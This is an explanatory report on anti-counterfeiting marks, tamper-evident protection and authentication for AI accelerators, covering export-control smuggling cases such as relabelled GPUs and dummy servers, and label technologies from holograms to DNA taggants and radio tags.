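# Anti-counterfeiting marks and tamper-evident authentication for AI chips

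## What has to be shown about an AI chip

Anti-counterfeiting marks and tamper-evident seals are ways to show that an object is genuine and that nobody has interfered with it. Makers of medicines, banknotes and electronic parts have long used them. Since about 2023, AI policy researchers have proposed putting them on AI accelerators, the chips used to train and run AI models, and on the servers that hold those chips. One proposed use is to help enforce export controls. The United States has restricted exports of advanced accelerators to China since October 2022, and its officials want to know whether exported chips stay where their licences allow. The other is to help verify any future agreement between governments to limit AI development, because each side would want a way to check the other's hardware.

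### From chip to rack

The best-known accelerators are data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units), which descend from graphics chips and do huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. They are installed as parts of larger assemblies. In NVIDIA's current Rubin generation, each GPU package holds 288 gigabytes of memory and two dies, each about as large as a chip factory can print in one exposure, according to HotHardware's *Here's NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin AI Superchip*. Two packages share a board with a general-purpose processor. NVIDIA calls the board a "superchip", although Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reveals Vera Rubin Superchip for the first time* compares it to a motherboard. The boards sit in server trays with network cards, and the trays slide into a rack.

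NVIDIA says the full rack has 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors. It also counts its own chips and the memory chips together, giving 12 per GPU, 30 per board and 1,296 per rack. The 36 boards hold 1,080 of these, so someone who examined every board would miss the 216 chips elsewhere in the rack.

Each level has its own identity, which does not substitute for another level's. NVIDIA's manual for its GPU management software lists most of these identities.

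| Level | What it holds | How to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPU package | Two dies and their memory | A unique number that software can read but that matches no physical label; surface markings with the place and week of packaging |
| Board | Two GPUs and a processor | A printed serial number, which several GPUs on one board may share |
| Tray | Boards and network cards | Its position in the chassis |
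| Chassis | The trays | A chassis serial number |

An inspector cannot identify the GPUs inside a chassis from its label. To read a GPU's own number, the inspector has to switch the machine on and trust the software that reports it. Checking the identity of the package is not enough either, because the package has separable parts. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, warn that an attacker might leave the chip alone and exploit the connections between components. They cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for data-centre AI work. One remedy they suggest is pairing, in which components compare identifiers and stop working in an unfamiliar combination.

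### Why governance looks to hardware

Compute governance means steering or checking AI development by controlling or overseeing the hardware it needs. The case for targeting hardware is that a chip is a physical object that only one party can hold at a time, while anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them around the world. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three properties that make computing power a workable target: large training runs need conspicuous amounts of power and equipment, sellers can withhold advanced chips, and regulators can count operations. The supply chain is also narrow. O'Gara and colleagues point to one dominant designer (NVIDIA), one dominant manufacturer (TSMC in Taiwan) and a handful of equipment suppliers. They also cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023.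 Rules for such a small class of products need not affect the rest of the electronics industry.

There are serious doubts about how long this will last. Better algorithms reduce the computing power a given capability requires, and developers have learned to spread training over ordinary internet connections. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents this way. If the largest models were trained this way too, there would be fewer big, visible clusters to inspect. A regulator could still check individual chips, but would have far more places to look.

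### Five separate questions

Suppose an inspector stands in front of a server, holding a register, a record that links each machine's identity to its owner, place and history. She might want to know any of five things:

1. Is the object genuine, meaning of the make and model on its label?
2. Is it the same unit that someone recorded earlier?
3. Has anyone modified it?
4. Where is it?
5. Who uses it, and for what?

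Authenticating an AI chip means showing that it is genuine and that it is the same unit that was registered. Showing that it is genuine requires a feature that only the real maker could have given it, such as a hard-to-copy mark or a secret key. Showing that it is the same unit also requires enrolment, in which somebody records the chip's mark, fingerprint or key at a trusted point so that an inspector can later compare her reading with the record. A chip can pass the first test and fail the second, for example if an operator has replaced a registered accelerator with a genuine one of the same model.

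Neither result shows that the chip is in its original state. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early plan for verifying rules on AI training, treats identity and tampering as separate checks. The inspector first matches the chip's serial number to the one she asked for, and later examines whether anyone has physically tampered with the mechanism that logs the chip's activity. Tamper evidence helps with the second check, but it can reveal only changes made after the protection was applied. If someone altered the design at the factory, the record made at enrolment already includes the alteration, so later comparisons with that record will not detect it. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines countermeasures for design through manufacture and concludes that no single one protects well enough.

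A chip's location can change overnight without leaving any trace on the chip. An inspector on site can establish where the chip is that day, and researchers have proposed remote checks for the other days. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require some form of location verification for exported chips. In the remote check that O'Gara and colleagues describe, servers at known places send the chip a challenge, and the chip signs a reply with its private key. The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. A reply that arrives after a time *t* comes from a distance of at most *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light, so a delay of ten milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. But if the owner can read out the key and load it onto another chip, the servers measure the distance to that other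 chip instead. A remote location check therefore needs authentication and protection against tampering as well as timing measurements.

Marks and tamper evidence are even less able to show how a chip is used. A genuine, untampered accelerator in the right building can train a model for a customer who cannot lawfully buy one but rents it through a cloud service. Ansari observes that export controls assume such access can be prevented but do not themselves provide a way to prevent it. Tools that do address use include identity checks on cloud customers, which Ansari rates as feasible in the near term, and on-chip meters that count operations, which he rates as still needing research.

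### Counterfeit, relabelled, dummy and diverted hardware

People in the chip trade tend to group bad parts together. Serge Leef, in slides for a hardware security workshop, puts cloned, counterfeit, recycled and re-marked chips into one class of supply-chain threat. This grouping makes sense for buyers, who in each case receive something other than what they ordered, but less so for export officials, whose main worry is often a chip with nothing wrong with it. The four terms below distinguish these cases, each with an invented example.

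A **counterfeit** is a part that does not match its own markings, including an older or used part that a seller passes off as better or new. For example, a reseller might sell a university 40 "new" accelerators whose chips are two generations old and have three years of wear.

**Relabelled hardware** is genuine hardware whose name, model or serial number someone has removed or replaced. For example, a trading company might ship servers full of export-controlled accelerators under model plates for an ordinary file server. Some relabelled hardware is also counterfeit, such as an old chip that has been re-marked. But smugglers usually relabel hardware to make it look less valuable than it is, which is the opposite of what counterfeiters do.

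A **dummy server** is a non-working replica that stands in for a real server during an inspection. For example, an operator who should have 100 servers might sell 60 of them and fill the gaps with empty cases that have the right front panels. US prosecutors have alleged the use of dummies in a case involving servers made by Super Micro.

**Diversion** means moving genuine hardware to a place or user that its export terms do not allow. For example, a cloud company with permission to run 500 accelerators in one country might truck them to a partner in another with their seals intact.

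A check that reads an identity from the chip itself and compares it with a trustworthy record does well against the first three. The old chip returns the wrong identity, the controlled accelerator returns its true model regardless of the plate on its case, and the empty case returns nothing. This works only if the inspector queries the chips instead of just counting cases. If she finds a dummy, she learns that a real server is missing but not where it went. The diverted accelerators would pass every such check because they are genuine, enrolled units that nobody has opened.

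### Evidence, resistance and response

Security engineers use the word "tamper-proof" warily. O'Gara and colleagues reserve it for measures that no relevant attacker has the means to defeat, a standard that is very hard to meet when the attacker may be a government with the chip in its own laboratory. Three more modest terms cover most real protections.

Tamper-evident hardware retains a trace of interference that an inspector can find afterwards, preferably quickly and cheaply. Tamper-resistant hardware makes interference difficult, and so too expensive for some attackers but not all. Tamper-responsive hardware reacts when it detects interference. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey of research needs, describes reactions ranging from deleting secrets stored on the chip (zeroization) to permanent self-destruction. A single product can combine all three types of protection.

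Tamper evidence is useful only if somebody inspects it. A tamper-responsive device works without an inspection, but if its sensors are electronic, they need power, even while the chip is in a shipping crate. It can also raise false alarms. If each device raised one every ten years, a cluster of 10,000 would have nearly three a day, and each might wipe the keys of a working accelerator in the middle of a training run. A false reading from a passive seal takes an inspector some time and an awkward conversation to resolve.

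### How much the adversary minds being caught

How much protection an AI chip needs depends on who might attack it and how much they fear discovery. A January 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers describes three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend heavily and do not care about discovery.

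Tamper evidence is useful in the first two settings because it deters cheaters who fear being caught. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on verifying AI agreements, borrows reasoning from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell to argue that cheating is not worthwhile when *p* × *C* > *G*, where *p* is the probability of detection, *C* the loss from being caught and *G* the expected gain. If cheating would bring in $10 million and exposure would cost $100 million, a detection rate above 10% is enough, so the seal need not hold against every attack. For an open adversary, *C* is close to zero, so no seal is a deterrent. Only hardware that withstands the attack or destroys what the attacker is after is useful against such an adversary.

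CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) found that much of the functionality needed to enforce rules on a chip already existed in commercial products, but that makers had not typically designed it to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. CNAS proposed a staged plan, starting with firmware updates that would tie exported chips to a renewable operating licence. The next stage was tamper evidence, a "promising and relatively feasible next step" that could be secure enough where occasional physical inspections are possible. Full tamper-proofing, which would make inspections less necessary, could wait for later generations of chips. Tamper evidence is easier to achieve because inspectors can catch tampering that the chip itself does not prevent.

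The word "relatively" matters, because the same report names tamper evidence, along with tamper-proofing, as the main technical challenge. It estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate hardware security. It also calls for a way to track who owns data-centre AI chips. The condition about inspections excludes some of the cases that export officials care about most, because inspectors can't check the seals on chips that have been smuggled to a country that doesn't admit them.

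The CNAS report is the usual starting point for tamper evidence as a policy for AI chips, but *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* raised the idea ten months earlier. It argued that most attacks on a chip do physical damage that is nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging.

Later work has mostly added engineering detail. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* pointed out that an enclosure around an accelerator must let out a lot of heat and let through very fast data links, and each opening is a potential weakness. O'Gara and colleagues considered enclosures for single devices, servers and whole racks, and noted that much existing research concerns low-power smart cards and microcontrollers, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts. Ansari collected 20 proposed hardware mechanisms, including chip registries, location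 checks and hardware off-switches. Like CNAS, he thinks it is enough for an attack to leave evidence for inspectors, as in the monitoring of nuclear material. He argues that a state could open and alter individual chips in a laboratory, but hardly thousands of them.

The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* relies less on the chip. Its design works with existing hardware and does not depend on seals, fingerprints or signing keys as the only defence against counterfeits and tampering, though it still requires guards, access controls and inspections.

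## Cases of fake, relabelled and dummy AI hardware

Police, prosecutors and journalists have documented all four deceptions. The counterfeits described below are gaming graphics cards and ordinary electronic components. The relabelled, dummy and diverted products are data-centre hardware, allegedly bound for China in almost every case.

### Counterfeit graphics cards and components

The GeForce RTX 4090 is an NVIDIA gaming graphics card that some buyers also use for AI. heise's *Counterfeit GeForce graphics cards* describes counterfeits that surfaced in China and looked exactly like genuine cards from established brands. People who took two of them apart on video found nothing odd about the circuit board. The graphics chip was probably from the previous generation, and someone had apparently sanded off its markings and engraved those of the newer chip. The two chips are about the same size,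 but the small components around them are visibly different, and the forgers had not disguised these.

An inspector who read only the markings would have passed both cards. Neither card still worked, so the people who opened them could not check how the chips identified themselves electronically. heise did not know whether working fakes were in circulation, or whether they could fool the programs that hobbyists use to identify a card. These cases therefore provide no evidence on whether electronic identity checks can detect fakes.

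The coolers and boards may well have been genuine. In late 2023, workshops in China were removing the chips and memory from RTX 4090 cards to build compact cards for servers, the same trade in rebuilt cards that O'Gara and colleagues mention. The leftover boards and coolers had no obvious use, and heise suggests that counterfeiters may have bought them. If so, a forger would not have had to fake the stickers or boxes either, and anyone checking a part other than the chip would have found a real NVIDIA product.

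A police case in Shenzhen involved much cheaper parts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Police bust chip counterfeiting outfit in China*, a ring there allegedly collected discarded chips, resurfaced them and marked them with high-specification part numbers from Infineon and Texas Instruments. It allegedly sold them to manufacturers through shell companies that posed as agents of foreign suppliers. Police investigated for four months and made at least one arrest, and officials then began working with suppliers to trace the affected batches. The article doesn't mention any buyer catching a fake through its own tests. According to the article, such chips can work well enough to pass inspection and then cause faults weeks later, when the equipment runs hot.

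These chips regulate power, and ordinary graphics cards and motherboards contain many of them. A manufacturer could unknowingly fit a counterfeit one to an otherwise genuine board. Checking the main processor's identity would not reveal it, because the processor itself would be genuine.

Tom's Hardware also mentions an earlier operation in which Chinese authorities seized more than 40,000 fake NVIDIA GPUs that sellers had relabelled as newer models. It says GPU scams mostly target uninformed consumers. None of these cases involves a data-centre accelerator. Data centres are probably harder to defraud this way, since an operator who installs hundreds of accelerators will soon notice if they run at half the expected speed.

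### The SANDKYAN labels

In December 2025, US prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper, a Houston-based investigation into AI chip smuggling, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Part of the case rests on guilty pleas and part on accusations, including the well-known claim about false labels.

Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to court documents, he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA H100 and H200 data-centre GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified the shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. More than $50 million in transfers from China helped pay for the scheme.

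In a complaint against Fanyue Gong, a Chinese citizen who owns a technology company in New York, prosecutors allege that his associates obtained GPUs through straw buyers, who claimed that the goods were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. At several US warehouses, people working for Gong allegedly replaced the NVIDIA labels with labels for SANDKYAN, a company that did not exist. The export papers then described the goods as generic computer parts.

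The U.S. Department of Justice says that the workers relabelled the GPUs, while Tom's Hardware says that the new labels went on cartons and pallets. If only the packaging was relabelled, an inspector could have discovered the deception by opening a carton. If the GPUs themselves were relabelled, the inspector would have had to recognise an H100 by sight or query the chip electronically to identify it.

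A third man, Benlin Yuan, ran the US subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. Prosecutors allege that he recruited people to inspect the mislabelled GPUs for a Hong Kong logistics company, and that he agreed to tell them not to say the goods were going to China. If so, the smugglers' side apparently wanted to check for itself that the GPUs were genuine, perhaps because the labels no longer identified them.

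Prosecutors did not explain in the announcement how they discovered the scheme, but they said federal authorities had detained some of the equipment. They accuse Yuan of discussing a false story that might get it released. Authorities seized more than $50 million in NVIDIA products and cash in the overall operation. The U.S. Department of Justice's Houston office updated its version of the announcement, *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, in January 2026 and still described the charges against Gong and Yuan as accusations.

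### Dummy servers in the Super Micro case

Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, is a Californian company that builds servers around NVIDIA's chips. On 19 March 2026 prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three people associated with it: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The company is not a defendant, as it said the same day in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

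The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a Southeast Asian firm, which it calls Company-1, ordered servers and claimed to be the end user. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan. They then went to Company-1. A logistics company allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

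Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. That figure covers everything it ordered, though news reports often give it as the amount smuggled. Prosecutors put a value on the diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth were diverted. New export rules were due to take effect on 13 May, and the indictment quotes a text message from Liaw that reads, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*).

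As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds, and that Chang helped produce false leases to suggest Company-1 had enough data-centre space for the servers it was buying. For an audit in late 2024, Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor from Super Micro's staff.

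A stricter audit followed in August 2025. Prosecutors say that the real servers were in China by then and that the defendants filled Company-1's warehouses with non-working replicas in Super Micro boxes. The U.S. Department of Justice refers to thousands of dummies, while Gerut refers to hundreds. Sun allegedly planned for about 100 workers, forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus to the hotel. According to the indictment, Super Micro's compliance worker was off site during the audit, at entertainment that Company-1 had paid for.

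The audit counted 2,107 units in three warehouses. According to Gerut, the number comes from a text that Sun sent to Liaw, who replied, "That's spectacular!" and placed new orders within days. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* attributes the count to Super Micro's compliance team. In both accounts, it was a count of objects that looked like servers. Neither mentions anyone switching one on, which would have exposed a replica at once.

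In December 2025 the US Commerce Department sent an officer for a post-shipment verification, a visit to check that exported goods are where they should be. Prosecutors allege that Sun and another broker brought out some of the same dummies and used a hair dryer to transfer labels and serial-number stickers to the boxes and replicas. An officer checking those stickers against a sales list could have found a match on an empty shell. Surveillance cameras recorded the work, on 18 December according to EconoTimes, the day before the inspection. Sun then allegedly introduced himself to the officer as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm and answered questions about the servers.

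It is unclear whether the officer believed him. Prosecutors wrote only that the dummies were there "in an attempt to pass" the inspection. They also have not said how they first learned of the scheme. The evidence they describe is largely camera footage and messages between the defendants, and they mention no test of the hardware.

A commentator named Rybicki told Fortune (2026) in May that the compliance function had apparently missed the scheme. That seems a little harsh on staff who had been worried enough to stop shipments. According to prosecutors, their suspicion was right, but the audit that should have confirmed it could not distinguish replicas from real servers. Super Micro's independent directors opened an investigation, and in August 2026 the company said it had disciplined employees in sales, technical support and business development, and dismissed some of them. Fortune (2026)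 also reported subpoenas from a grand jury and from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator.

The three defendants are now in different legal positions:

| Defendant | Plea | Next known date |
|---|---|---|
| Liaw | Not guilty, 1 April 2026 | In court on 3 May 2027 |
| Sun | Guilty to four counts, 8 October 2026 | Sentencing on 8 September 2027 |
| Chang | None; prosecutors say he is at large | None |

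Reports disagree on some of these dates. Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) gives the date of Liaw's plea, and Sun also pleaded not guilty that day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling billions of dollars*. The judge had set the trial for 2 November 2026. In June he moved it to March 2027 because the grand jury's subpoena to the company might produce documents that would help the defence, according to Rubenfeld's *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (2026). The May date comes from a 1 December EconoTimes article, the most recent of these accounts, which does not specify whether the trial starts then.

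Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October, according to both *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story, and *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). EconoTimes also dates Sun's plea agreement to 12 November, but the plea must be older because the Reuters story reported it on 10 October from a court filing.

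Sun admitted conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. His plea agreement requires him to provide information and testify if prosecutors ask. The plea proves nothing against Liaw, who denies the charges. The text messages and what Liaw knew about the dummies remain matters for the trial.

### Genuine servers in the wrong country

On 27 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a server system with 72 NVIDIA Blackwell chips, which US rules prohibit shipping to China, was in a Shanghai data centre. Its reporters had identified the chips from serial numbers in Chinese documents. Three days later the system's manufacturer, the Taiwanese company Gigabyte, said the numbers matched a server it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped*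 (2026). Gigabyte did not name the customer and said it did not know how the server had reached Shanghai. It requires buyers to promise in writing not to divert its products.

This check, made about a year after the sale, compared two sets of records. It worked because somebody in China had written down the real serial numbers and Gigabyte still had its sales records. Without the sales records, an inspector at the data centre would have had nothing to connect the machine to Malaysia.

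A serial number on paper does not prove that the machine is in the building, as the stickers in the Super Micro case suggest. In this case, there is some separate evidence of the equipment's location. Reuters had reported days earlier that companies linked to the same businesswoman as the data centre had used up to $270 million worth of AI computing equipment to secure financing, and Chinese central bank records placed much of it at the same site.

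On 15 October 2026, Malaysian customs officers intercepted a shipment of 30 servers in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's airport, with advanced AI chips worth 49.5 million ringgit (about $12 million). According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*, early investigations indicated that the shipment had come from one Asian country and was bound for another, but officials did not name the countries. They suspect a smuggling syndicate that uses Malaysia as a transit hub, and have seized $25 million worth of chips in cases linked to it.

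Other prosecutions involve real hardware and false claims about its destination. In a Los Angeles case, the shipments were labelled for Malaysia or Singapore, where exports needed no licence at the time, and the paperwork appeared valid when the shipments left the United States. In Tampa, prosecutors allege that the buyer of record was a property company that had never completed a deal. In another case, prosecutors accuse two US citizens and a Hong Kong national of routing servers to China through a company in Thailand, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. Taiwanese prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 servers with NVIDIA's B300 chips entered China. The Commerce Department has since announced licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and two other countries.

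The method predates AI chips. Super Micro itself pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran. According to Gerut, it had sent servers and parts through a distributor in Dubai six times between 2001 and 2003. Prosecutors charged none of the founders in that case.

### How common each kind is

Diversion is by far the most common deception in the cases involving AI accelerators. EconoTimes counts five US prosecutions with 14 defendants, and the four it describes individually allegedly involve real NVIDIA products. The relabelling and the dummies served to hide diversion. The SANDKYAN labels allegedly helped get accelerators out of the United States, and the replicas took the place of diverted servers.

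Smugglers need dummies only if they expect an inspection, so the existence of only one large case may reflect how rarely anyone inspects more than how rarely smugglers would use replicas. More inspections could well lead to more dummies, at least while inspectors only count boxes and read stickers.

The scale of the smuggling is harder to judge. The Malaysian seizure works out at about $400,000 per server. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy roughly 6,000 servers. But prices vary widely between models, and prosecutors have not said how many of Company-1's servers went to China. The sums in different cases can't sensibly be added together, because some are purchases, some are attempted exports and some are seizures. The cases show that smuggling runs to at least hundreds of millions of dollars, but not what share of it the authorities catch.

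Prosecuted cases are also a skewed sample. US prosecutors need a suspect or a transaction within their reach, and the Super Micro case relies heavily on messages and video that more careful smugglers would not have left behind. If a relabelled crate clears customs, the records show an ordinary export of computer parts. A diverted server is more likely to be discovered because it may run for years in a building where people list it in documents, as happened in Shanghai.

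Counterfeits in the smuggling trade may be the least likely to be reported, because someone who pays for banned accelerators and receives old chips with new markings can hardly complain to NVIDIA or the police. Yuan's alleged recruitment of inspectors suggests that people in the trade take this risk seriously, but it doesn't show how often buyers are cheated.

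## How marks authenticate branded goods

Serial-number stickers like those in the Super Micro case are easy to print and, if prosecutors are right, easy to move with a hair dryer. Makers of medicines, cigarettes and luxury goods have long faced the same problem, so they add features to a label or product that a forger would struggle to reproduce. A feature that every genuine item shares, such as a hologram, identifies only the make. Identifying one enrolled unit requires a feature that differs from item to item, such as the grain of a sheet of paper.

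### Overt, covert and forensic marks

The trade sorts marks by what an inspector needs to detect them. ISO's *Security and resilience* (2020), an international guideline for choosing authentication methods, defines a covert mark as one that the senses cannot detect until an informed person uses a tool. The guideline's contents list, published by the German standards body DIN, includes two other categories, overt and forensic, and three ways to inspect a mark: human senses, an authentication tool and forensic analysis.

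| Category | What the inspector needs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Overt | Eyes or fingertips, and knowledge of the genuine mark | Holograms, colour-changing ink, raised printing |
| Covert | A tool, such as an ultraviolet lamp or a magnetic detector | Invisible fluorescent fibres, magnetic elements |
| Forensic | A laboratory or a specialised instrument | DNA and other chemical tracers |

Sources draw the boundaries between these categories differently. The European Commission's *Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/576* (2018), which lists security features for tobacco packs, has a "semi-covert" group for marks that a simple lamp, filter or pen reveals, and it classes DNA as covert. *Anti-Counterfeit Technologies* (Bansal, Malla and colleagues, 2012), a review of methods for medicines, classes chemical and biological tags as forensic.

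According to Bansal and colleagues, buyers can check overt marks themselves, but forgers imitate them easily, and a poor imitation can falsely reassure people. Covert marks depend on strict secrecy. Forensic marks resist copying better, but they cost more, and neither the authorities nor the public are likely to have the means to read them.

The same review reports that forgers often duplicate a protective technology within 12 to 18 months, so makers have to keep changing it. Pharmacists and patients can't be expected to keep up. Accelerators stay in service for years, so an inspector would find several generations of marks in one building and would need a register listing which mark each unit should have.

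### Holograms and colour-shifting inks

A security hologram is a thin film with microscopic ridges, spaced about as closely as the wavelength of visible light. The ridges send different colours off at different angles, so the image changes when someone tilts the film. A photocopy doesn't reproduce this change because the copier captures the view from only one angle. Colour-shifting inks contain flakes made of very thin layers. Light reflecting from the top and bottom of a layer travels slightly different distances, which strengthens some colours and cancels others. Tilting the flake alters this difference in distance, which changes the colour.

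Enrolment is simple because the maker doesn't need to record anything for each item. The maker produces a master, stamps the same image on every label and tells inspectors what to look for. An inspector tilts the label and compares what she sees with the description. Copying is hard mainly because a forger needs specialised equipment or materials. *Marking Technologies*, part of a guide from the EU's intellectual property office (EUIPO), distinguishes between protection from the physical nature of the mark, as here, and protection from information in a pattern. Physical protection does not help if someone steals a roll of genuine labels.

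Makers can put further features inside a hologram. Bansal and colleagues describe designs with a visible image for the public and scrambled images, tiny text or ultraviolet ink for trained examiners. Some designs also have serial numbers, which let a maker link the label to one unit.

Holograms are usually glued to products, so they may be moved from one product to another, and Bansal and colleagues list reuse among the drawbacks of overt marks. Ink printed directly onto the product is harder to move. It is also cheap and easy to apply, although EUIPO's *Inks* describes it as most common on paper goods.

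### Chemical tracers and DNA

A taggant is a chemical or physical tracer that a maker adds to a material, such as ink, plastic or a coating, so that a suitable reader can recognise it. The maker records the tracer's recipe, and an inspector checks a sample for the same recipe. EUIPO's *Chemical & Physical Technologies* explains that a taggant usually authenticates a product without identifying the individual unit, because a whole batch normally shares one recipe. Adding the tracer costs little, but reading it can require expensive equipment or a laboratory, so an inspector often can't get an answer on the spot.

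DNA is an attractive tracer because the order of its four chemical building blocks can encode a great deal of information. *Unlocking the potential of DNA-based tagging* (Kuzdraliński, Miśkiewicz and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual steps. The maker synthesises a sequence, protects it (often inside silica) and adds it to an object or its ink. A checker later takes a sample, extracts the DNA and copies it using the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which starts from short matching pieces called primers. Some firms keep the primers secret so that they work as a key. The checker can then confirm that the right DNA is present or read its sequence.

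In principle, PCR can detect a single molecule of DNA. Makers can therefore use tiny amounts in a tag, but a stray trace can contaminate the test and produce a false positive. Kuzdraliński and colleagues also doubt suppliers' common claim that nobody can copy a DNA tag. One supplier, SelectaDNA, uses tiny printed dots as its main mark and DNA as a back-up, because laboratory tests add cost and delay. Another, Applied DNA Sciences, makes the plant-derived tags that US military buyers once required on microchips.

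More recent designs try to make the tag itself harder to copy. Tafazoli Yazdi, Nejjar and Hochrein (2025), in *POSERS*, argue that a fixed sequence shared by a whole batch will become less secure as DNA synthesis and sequencing improve. Their tag is a mixture of huge numbers of mostly random strands. The mixture has 20 parts, and each part follows one secret rule about which building blocks may appear at one position. A genuine strand therefore obeys at least one of the 20 rules. In the tested design, a completely random strand breaks all of them with probability

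*p* = (3/4)¹⁰ × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻⁵.

Examining about 250,000 strands would reduce the chance of missing a fully random forgery to one in a million. In the experiment, none of the 1,029,652 distinct strands from the genuine sample broke all the rules. In a random control sample, 29 of 468,156 did, against an expected 26. The team also tried the tag on paper. The result is convincing for random forgeries. However, the check needed a laboratory sequencing machine, so it would be hard for customs officers to use.

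A taggant inside a moulded part or a coating is difficult to remove without damaging the material, but if someone moves a label to another product, any taggant in the label moves with it.

### Copy-detection patterns

A copy-detection pattern is a small printed block of random black and white dots, often next to a barcode. The dots are so fine that even the original printer blurs some of them. A forger who photographs the print and prints it again loses more detail, and authentication relies on detecting that extra loss. For enrolment, the maker stores the digital design or an image of each printed label. An inspector photographs the label, software aligns the photograph with the stored version, and the label passes if the two are similar enough. If every label has its own pattern, the maker can also identify individual labels.

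Ordinary phones may be good enough to authenticate copy detection patterns. *Mobile authentication of copy detection patterns* (2021) reports a test that used a modern phone under normal lighting to check industrially printed patterns against four types of copied fake. Machine learning could distinguish originals from fakes even without training on those fakes, though the finding applies only to the types of fake and the pattern design tested.

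Nakra, Wu and Wong (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of paper-based authentication, describe the patterns as vulnerable to forgers who use generative models. They put the error rate for barcodes, these patterns and radio tags at 1% to 10%, too high for a large supply chain. Even at 1%, an inspector who checked 10,000 labels would get about 100 wrong results.

Better references can reduce the errors. In *Assessing the Viability of Synthetic Physical Copy Detection Patterns*, Chaban, Pulfer and Voloshynovskiy (2024) compared photographs with a computed prediction of how the printed pattern should look, instead of with the original digital design. This substantially improved accuracy on a scanner and a range of phones, but they concluded that making the method work across many kinds of device needs more research. That limitation may matter less for a government inspection, because the agency can issue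 every inspector the same reader.

### Radio tags

A passive radio-frequency identification (RFID) tag is a small chip with an antenna and no battery. The maker enrols a tag by writing an identifier to it and linking that identifier to a product. A reader's radio field powers the chip, which sends back the identifier, and the reader looks it up in a database. A reader can read many tags at once without a line of sight, which makes the tags popular in warehouses. *Combating the Counterfeit* (2025), a review of anti-counterfeiting hardware, puts the price of a tag between a few cents and a few euros.

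A plain tag returns the same number every time it is read. Nakra and colleagues consider such tags little safer than barcodes, because a copy that returns the same number passes as genuine when checked against the database. A cryptographic tag uses a secret key to answer a fresh challenge each time, like the chips in the remote location checks described earlier, so a forger can't reuse recorded replies. The forger has to extract the key from the chip, so security depends on the chip's tamper resistance. Toreini, Shahandashti and Hao (2017) point out in *Texture to the Rescue* that tamper resistance can add significantly to production costs.

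AI accelerators can hold cryptographic keys themselves, and some chips derive a key from their own manufacturing differences (a physical unclonable function, or PUF). A separate radio tag is therefore most useful on things without electronics, such as crates, cases and seals. A cryptographic tag proves only that the tag itself is genuine, so it would still pass the check if someone moved it to an empty server case.

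### Fingerprints from random texture

Many objects already have a feature that nobody, including their maker, can reproduce on demand. When a paper mill pours wet pulp onto a wire mesh, the fibres settle and tangle at random, so no two sheets come out the same. To use this texture as a fingerprint, a maker scans the object and stores the result, usually as a string of bits. An inspector later scans the object again and counts how many bits differ from the stored string.

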